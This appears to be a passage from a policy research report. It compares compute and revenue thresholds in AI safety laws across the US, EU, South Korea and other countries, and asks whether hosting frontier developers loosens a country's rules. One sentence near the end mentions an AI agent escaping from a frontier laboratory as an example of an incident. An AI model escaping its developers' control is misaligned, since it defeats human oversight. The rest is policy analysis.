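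California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All must report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a new model. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework. CSIS reports that the final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue tests.

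### Which developers are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI, a research institute, has published estimates for many of the largest AI models. Its list dates from mid-2025, so it leaves out later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes | Yes |
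| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Yes | Disputed |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably | No |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | Uncertain | No |

The uncertainty is large enough to change which law applies. When Epoch AI estimated compute from a model's test scores, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2 relied partly on such scores. If that estimate is too high by the same factor, the true figure is about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI has probably raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 since the list in the table, because CSIS, which also used Epoch AI's data, counted it among three models above 10^26 in May 2026. Epoch AI gave no figure for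 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but thought it was above 10^25.

By CSIS's count, SB 53 would have covered only OpenAI and xAI. The number is probably higher now, because Anthropic and Google have trained newer models and easily pass the revenue test. New York's new register of large developers should be more accurate than outside estimates, because the companies know how much compute they used.

#### Mistral and Cohere

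Mistral is the European developer most likely to face the EU's stricter duties. It released both of the models in the table before August 2025, so the Act gives it until August 2027 to comply for those models. Mistral Large 3 has no such grace period, but it may fall below the threshold. The EU's threshold is low enough to cover Mistral, but it is unclear whether any of its models must already meet the stricter duties.

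Epoch AI's list includes no model from the Canadian company Cohere. Cohere's Command A, released in 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would have needed about 15 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold. Schwab and colleagues place both Mistral and Cohere below 10^26 training operations as of July 2026.

#### Korean developers

The list has no Korean model either. In August 2026, four teams in the government's contest had new models: Motif-3, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2 250B (Shin & Kim, *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델*, 2026). If Solar Open2 250B has 250 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, it would need about 67 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, but only about 7 trillion to pass the EU's threshold.

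Korean models also trail the state of the art. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the best of the four Korean models scored 47 on an index of AI performance, compared with 63 for Claude Opus. A Korean developer could therefore exceed the 10^26 threshold and still avoid the duty because its model was behind the best foreign ones.

| Law | Covered at home | Covered from elsewhere |
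| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Possibly Mistral | The largest American developers |
| South Korea, Article 32 | No developer known | Probably the largest American developers |
| California, SB 53 | OpenAI, and probably Anthropic and Google | Any other developer that meets the tests |
| New York, RAISE Act | No developer known | The same companies as in California |

At first, the Korean government did not think its rule covered any developer. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the compute threshold, although the government expected some to do so soon. In January 2026, according to Asia News Network, the government still believed that no model in the world met the criteria. The September report is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. But if officials believed that no model met the threshold, they can't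 have chosen 10^26 to put foreign developers at an immediate disadvantage.

### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model was that large at the time. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* predicted in 2024 that the first would appear that year or the next, and Grok-3 did so in February 2025. The order therefore spared every American developer at first, but it was bound to cover the leading ones once they trained larger models, so it would have been a poor way to protect them.

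CSIS says the number remains the reference point for most state bills and was a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their rules for models at about the same time. New York is the clearest case of copying, since it uses the same compute threshold as California but hosts no frontier developer that it might want to spare.

#### South Korea's drafting record

South Korea has the best record of how a threshold was drafted. In a 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT says it chose the threshold of 10^26 in view of advances in AI technology and foreign regulation, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The ministry took the figure from the United States, and Asia Business Daily traces it to an American national security memorandum.

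The same press release notes that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26, so officials knew of both thresholds and chose California's looser one. They also wrote that they had focused on promoting AI rather than regulating it, partly to help the domestic industry grow. That remark concerns the whole decree, so it doesn't prove that they chose the threshold to protect Korean developers, but it makes that motive more plausible.

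When the ministry drafted the decree, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would probably have exempted Korean developers too. But the government was paying for models meant to come close to the world's best, and a successful one could easily have needed more than that. The higher threshold let the competing developers train larger models and stay exempt. The ministry copied the US threshold instead of the EU's, probably because it wanted to promote the industry.

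#### The EU's lower threshold

When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini Ultra, but no known European model. In March 2024, Clark (2024) guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that Mistral Large, a French model, was already above it. He linked the EU's threshold to training runs costing more than $10 million and the American one to runs costing more than $100 million, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

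France asked for a higher threshold in the final weeks before the member states approved the Act. This is the clearest known attempt to change a threshold in a way that would have helped a domestic developer. It failed in a negotiation among 27 countries, most of which had no company like Mistral to protect. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, could set its threshold without other countries' agreement.

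#### Revenue and cost tests in the American states

California's tests single out the largest companies, so they don't spare the state's most important ones. The revenue test does help start-ups. A well-funded company with few customers could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and avoid publishing a safety framework, though it would still have to report incidents. Many such start-ups are in California, but the test treats foreign ones the same way.

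Legislators knew that small developers could be dangerous. CSIS quotes a clause dropped from SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general still could not have extended the rules to those developers without a new law. If legislators had cared only about covering the riskiest models, they would have had little reason to consider revenue.

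In other states, legislators seem to have set thresholds to catch a foreign company. An earlier version of New York's bill covered "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if the computing cost was at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek's R1. The final law does not mention distillation. CSIS suspects a similar aim behind a Michigan bill that covers models costing over $5 million if the developer has also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. Both proposals would fit a policy of being strict with foreign developers, but they would also have applied to American companies, and CSIS infers the motive from the timing and the figures.

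#### Does compute measure risk?

All these laws could plausibly be meant to cover the riskiest models, since more compute generally makes a model more capable. But the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, according to Quinn Emanuel, so a law with that aim also needs a way to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The EU has one, while South Korea and California apparently do not. The EU's rule therefore fits that aim best.

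### When domestic developers reach the threshold

More than a few models will probably meet the compute condition in South Korea's threshold, although Min argues that the threshold ensures that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one, and more than 200 by 2030. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about 4.6-fold a year. A developer that kept up this pace would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 18 months.

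The requirement that a model be state of the art could protect Korean developers for much longer than the compute threshold. As the frontier advances, a company that stays two years behind may pass 10^26 operations without ever meeting that requirement. Foreign companies that fall behind also benefit, but the requirement suits a country whose developers are trying to catch up.

Governments can also change the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold because tens of models would soon exceed it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10^26 would let the EU concentrate on the most advanced models. It would also free Mistral from the stricter duties unless the Commission designated one of its models.

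South Korea could face this choice with a model it has paid for. Money Today reports that the science ministry is considering giving its limited supply of AI chips to a single developer instead of several, because Korean models are so far behind. That would make a Korean model more likely to reach the 10^26 threshold. The threshold is in a decree rather than the act, so the government could raise it without asking the National Assembly. If the government did so just before a Korean model qualified, there would be a much stronger case than there is now that it was sparing a domestic developer.

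## What do comparisons across many jurisdictions show?

A single country's record can't show whether other countries with similar industries behave the same way. The broadest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions. Their results hint that countries with small AI industries draft stricter rules than countries with large ones. In a direct comparison of seven countries, including the two hosts, the answer depends on which laws one counts.

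### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions. Four are in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), five in South or East Asia (India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), and two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The last is Australia. Schwab and colleagues chose them for regional spread and because the team could read their languages, so the sample is not random.

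In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing systemic risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each relevant section of a document, they recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked every one against the original text.

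The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. They include France and Germany, whose binding rules all come from the EU, and apparently the UAE, whose only binding provisions apply in Dubai's financial centre.

These totals are a poor guide to how strictly a country treats AI developers. Brazil's 18 provisions are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules. The paper counts one of these documents, which governs how courts use AI, as binding but labels it soft law in the reference list. Britain's 12 are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea has fewer binding provisions than either country, but some of them apply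 to developers. The method also gives more weight to a law that spreads its duties over many sections.

Binding duties on developers are rare in every area. Sixteen jurisdictions have some provision on assessing systemic risk, but only the EU and South Korea legally require developers across the whole economy to assess it. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding. Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Among 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI and 24 concern a capability.

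A government that cannot regulate a developer before release would probably regulate uses in this way. But the sample includes no country that hosts a leading developer, so it cannot show whether host countries regulate differently. A jurisdiction can also place duties on developers without hosting the leading ones, as the EU and South Korea do.

#### Does South Korea require testing?

The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its chapter on evaluation lists two such duties, one in the EU's AI Act and one in Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act.

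Article 30 is a weak basis for the second answer. It is mainly about government support for verifying and certifying AI systems. Under the article, companies should also try to obtain certification before offering high-impact AI, a category based on use rather than capability, but a company that tries and fails may still offer the system.

Article 32, which covers the most capable models, requires risk assessment but specifies no tests, so the abstract is right if "evaluation duty" means a duty to test a model. South Korea still has a binding safety duty on developers, which is what matters for the comparison of seven countries below.

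### Demanding bills in countries with small AI industries

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills that would require developers to assess systemic risks and test their models. Schwab and colleagues say all four bills would also require developers to report incidents, but their own data show this requirement only in Brazil's bill.

The paper contrasts these bills with the voluntary approaches of places with more developed AI industries, such as Japan and Singapore. It ranks the nineteen jurisdictions other than the EU by a composite score of national weight. The text says that three of the four countries with demanding bills are in the lower half, but the paper's table puts all four there. The paper says its mapping "raises but cannot answer" the question of whether ambitious rules and a strong AI industry are inversely related.

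One reason for this caution is that the sample excludes the United States and China. None of the countries in it has frontier developers, so the study cannot measure how hosting them affects safety rules. At most, it can compare countries with smaller and larger AI industries below the frontier.

None of the four bills has become law, either. Brazil's has been before Congress since 2023 and Chile's since 2024. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form. One said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text at public hearings. A government gives up little by proposing a strict bill, because developers do not have to comply until it passes.

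Governments with larger AI industries have still proposed strict bills. Canada's failed act would have placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose systems, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. The mapping omits both because it excludes lapsed bills and American law. A researcher who compared every bill since 2022 might find no inverse relation between the size of an AI industry and the strictness of the bills.

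The composite score is also a poor measure of a country's AI industry. It includes military spending, diplomatic influence and membership of international forums, and countries even score higher for having AI legislation. Some countries do not fit the pattern. South Korea ranks fourth and has a binding law. Peru, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria all rank near the bottom, but Peru has only a criminal statute on AI and South Africa has nothing that met the researchers' criteria.

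### Seven countries and one question

A simpler test is to ask which of the seven countries examined in detail here have any binding safety duty in force for developers of general-purpose models. The answers below are for early December 2026.

| Country | Duty in force? | Basis for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Federal law: no. State law: yes | No comprehensive federal AI statute; California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 |
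| China | Yes, mainly on content | The 2023 measures require security assessments of chatbots and similar services for the public |
| France | EU law: yes. Domestic law: no | The AI Act's duties on models began in August 2025, and fines became possible a year later |
| United Kingdom | No | The binding provisions on AI do not cover model developers |
| Canada | No | A voluntary code and an institute without regulatory powers |
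| South Korea | Yes | Article 32 has applied since January 2026, though the ministry is deferring most fines |
| United Arab Emirates | No | The only binding provisions concern personal data in Dubai's financial centre |

The entries for the United States and China match the policy summaries by Prabhakar and colleagues, which run to 15 August 2026. The American export order of June does not change the federal entry, because it applied to one company and the government later lifted it. The White House's demand for outside audits does not change the entry either, because it is not based on a statute. The powers over AI proposed in Britain's cybersecurity bill are not yet in force.

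Whether hosts appear to have stricter rules depends on how one codes the entries that have two possible answers, and on how one defines "host" and "safety duty".

| What counts | Hosts with a duty | Others with a duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law for the United States, EU law for France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| The same, with Britain as a host | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| State law for the United States, domestic law for France | 2 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
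| Law from any level of government | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| National law only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Law from any level, but only on severe risks | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 |

Hosts look much stricter when state law is counted for the United States and only domestic law is counted for France, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Three of the seven countries then have a duty, including both hosts. Seven countries form 21 possible pairs, and in three of those pairs both countries have a duty. If hosting made no difference, there would be a one-in-seven chance that both hosts had a duty.

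That count is also inconsistent, because it includes state law for the United States but excludes EU law for France. The first count does the opposite. Counting law from every level, or only national law, is more consistent, and hosts look somewhat stricter either way. But this result depends on China, whose security assessments mostly control what chatbots say. If only rules about severe risks are counted, China no longer counts, and the difference nearly disappears.

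GIGA groups the countries differently. In early 2025 it put the United States, China, Britain and the UAE among the countries with light regulation, France and South Korea among those favouring comprehensive rules, and Canada in between. By this grouping, neither host is strict, while two of the other five countries are. GIGA wrote before California passed SB 53, but China already had binding rules on generative AI. GIGA's classification of China as lightly regulated is a judgement about the country's overall approach, not about whether a particular duty exists.

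Coding each country as "yes" or "no" also hides how much the duties differ. South Korea counts as "yes", and so does France if one includes EU law, but the EU's maximum fine for developers is hundreds of times as large as South Korea's. Seven countries are also too few to settle the question, even if every country were coded correctly. If both hosts had a duty and no other country did, chance alone would produce that result one time in 21.

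Adding more countries to the comparison would make chance a less likely explanation, but there would still be only two hosts, the United States and China. They are also the world's two largest economies and military rivals, so no comparison of countries at one point in time can separate the effect of hosting AI developers from the effects of economic size and rivalry.

### Other explanations for the differences

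#### Legal tradition

Legal tradition fits the first count slightly better than hosting fits any of the counts. China, France, South Korea and the UAE rely mainly on codified law, while the United States, Britain and most of Canada have common-law systems, in which court decisions play a larger part. In the first count, which includes American federal law and EU law, three of the four codified-law countries have a duty and none of the three common-law countries do. Chance would produce that split about one time in nine. But if one counts California's law and leaves out the EU's, two of the four codified-law countries have a duty, as does one of the three common-law countries. With so few countries, a researcher can find a way of counting that favours almost any theory.

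#### Party

Political party explains a good deal about AI rules in the United States, where federal policy changed with the president while the industry stayed in place. The Brookings study of state bills also found more activity in Democratic-leaning states. Party explains less elsewhere. Canada's Liberals introduced the AI act and later decided not to revive it, and Britain's Labour Party promised a law and then postponed it. Both of South Korea's main parties supported the AI Basic Act.

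#### EU membership

France has binding duties on developers because it belongs to the EU, even though its government opposed such duties in 2023. Counting EU law for France therefore measures a collective decision rather than the French government's preferences. A larger study that treated all 27 member states as separate cases would have the same problem. It would add many countries with strict rules and no important AI developer, but all of those rules would come from one law.

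#### Public opinion

Countries might also regulate AI differently because their citizens want different things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was high in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

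Respondents also chose between pairs of invented policies that differed in their aim, in who would regulate, and in whether regulation was national or international. On average, they chose safety-first policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first policies. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in India and China. In China, the difference was not statistically significant.

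Public opinion does not seem to determine the rules. The British have one of the strongest preferences for safety in the survey, but Britain has no binding law that imposes a duty on developers. Americans have similar views, and their federal government has not passed a law either. Lundgren and Tallberg also conclude that regulation is often out of step with what citizens want.

One suggested explanation for the weaker preference for safety in China and India is that people in countries with significant AI sectors want growth through technology. If so, hosting an AI industry could loosen rules by changing what citizens want. But the United States has the largest AI industry, and its citizens clearly prefer safety.

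The survey also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it does not show whether people want governments to test frontier models. Officials may also pay more attention to elites than to the wider public. Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, though they too preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies.

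#### Incidents

AI incidents explain when rules were passed better than they explain why rules differ between countries. The AI Incident Database, which Schwab and colleagues cite, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But people in every country could read about these incidents. The EU, South Korea and California had also all passed their laws before the more alarming laboratory incidents of 2026.

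Hosting frontier laboratories also makes incidents more likely, such as an AI agent escaping from one of them, and an incident may lead the government to tighten its rules. A study that compared only countries with equal numbers of incidents would miss this part of hosting's effect on the rules.

### Do rules determine where the industry goes?

The strictness of a country's rules may also affect whether it has an AI industry. GIGA expects permissive countries to attract more business. If that is right, countries with many AI companies would tend to have light rules even if the companies had no influence on their governments.

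Rules can also attract an industry. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. Such laws make data processing more expensive, so companies may process less data, but they may also move the remaining processing into the country. The study followed 158 countries from 2010 to 2024, and 71 of them adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's.

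Across all the countries, a stricter law was followed by about 0.7 more new data centres a year, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The increase was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers and so probably handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 more data centres a year, an increase of a third over the average before the law.

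Two checks suggest that the laws caused at least some of this increase. Before the laws changed, the number of new data centres followed similar trends in countries that later tightened their rules and in those that did not. The laws also had no apparent effect on the number of cryptocurrency mining facilities, which handle no personal data. If governments had been encouraging data centres of every kind at the same time, that number should have increased too.

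The result is still less certain than one might expect from a study of 71 countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta examined six subgroups, and only one effect was statistically significant at the usual level. The EU's member states also share a single data protection law, so the countries' decisions were not all independent. Finally, the checks would not detect whether a government tightened its law just before a surge of investment because it expected one.

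A company can comply with a data-transfer law by building a data centre in the country, but doing so would not exempt its model from a safety test. AI safety rules are therefore less likely than data-transfer laws to attract developers, though a limit on training could still drive them away. If it did, this reverse causation would make the countries that host developers look more lenient than they otherwise would.

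Reverse causation, in which safety rules affect where companies locate, is unlikely to explain where the leading developers began, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all existed before any government had binding rules on frontier models. Older laws on copyright, privacy or immigration may have affected their choice of country. Reverse causation is a greater concern for new data centres and smaller companies, whose locations can still depend on safety rules.

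### A study that could identify the effect

A better study would follow countries as they gain or lose developers, much as Kässi and Lehdonvirta followed them through changes in the law. It could estimate

$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \eta_t + \beta H_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

where $Y_{ct}$ is the strictness of country $c$'s rules for developers in year $t$, and $H_{ct}$ is 1 if the country hosts a developer that year and 0 if it does not. The term $\alpha_c$ captures lasting differences between countries, such as legal tradition. The term $\eta_t$ captures events that affect every country at once, such as the release of ChatGPT, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ covers everything else. The effect of hosting is $\beta$, which is negative if hosting loosens the rules.

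Comparing countries that gained an AI developer with countries that did not works only if both groups would otherwise have changed their rules in the same way. The result can depend on which country is chosen for comparison. France drafted binding duties in 2022 but opposed them in 2023, after Mistral was founded. Italy also opposed them, although it had no comparable developer, so comparing France with Italy suggests that Mistral made little difference. Spain drafted binding duties in autumn 2023, so comparing France with Spain suggests a large effect. But Spain was chairing the negotiations and had to find a compromise, so its draft may not reflect what its government wanted.

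The gain or loss of a developer must also have little to do with the country's AI policy. Google's decision to move authority from London to California may qualify, because the main reason seems to have been competition with other American developers. Canada's purchase of a stake in Cohere would not qualify, because it was part of the government's AI strategy.

The study would need a check like the one with cryptocurrency mining. Rules on deepfakes in elections, for example, place little burden on frontier developers, so a developer's arrival should hardly affect those rules. If they loosened as much as the rules on model testing, a general turn against regulation would explain the change better than the developer's arrival.

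Copying between jurisdictions would also hide part of the effect. New York, for example, adopted much of California's wording. Researchers would have to trace where each important clause came from and leave out the copied ones.

#### Measuring strictness

The scoring method of Prabhakar and colleagues would help because researchers using it decide which documents count before anyone assigns a score. Several people should score each text independently, preferably without knowing which country wrote it. The researchers should also publish the result under every reasonable way of counting, because the answers for the seven countries depend so much on that choice.

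Existing indices cover many more countries but would be a poor substitute for a measure of how strict AI safety rules are. The Government AI Readiness Index rates 195 governments, and part of each score reflects the strength of the country's technology sector. A country with a large AI industry would therefore get a higher score even if it had no safety rules.

#### Finding enough cases

The greatest difficulty is the small number of cases. Kässi and Lehdonvirta studied 71 countries that changed their laws and still could not estimate the average effect precisely. Only a few countries have gained or lost an important AI developer since 2022, so a statistical study of national laws would probably be inconclusive for years.

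Individual legislators offer many more cases than jurisdictions do. Researchers could compare how members of the same party in the California legislature voted on SB 1047 and its amendments, depending on whether their districts have many or few AI jobs. These legislators share a legal system, an economy and a governor. Close votes would be the most useful, because votes like the US Senate's 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state laws show almost no variation between legislators.

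Such a study would measure only the effect of local pressure to protect jobs and companies. It could not measure the effect of rivalry with China or of the power to inspect a laboratory, because both are the same for every member of a legislature. To study those, researchers would still need detailed histories of individual decisions, including drafts, meeting records and the test results that officials saw.

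Researchers could publish predictions about events that would test their explanations before those events happen. If regulators approve Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, Germany will gain a second headquarters of a larger developer. If the German government wants to protect its developers, it should then press for looser EU rules on the kind of models Cohere trains, but not necessarily on the largest American models. If Germany's position does not change, or changes equally for both kinds of model, that would be evidence against the explanation that governments set their positions to protect their developers.
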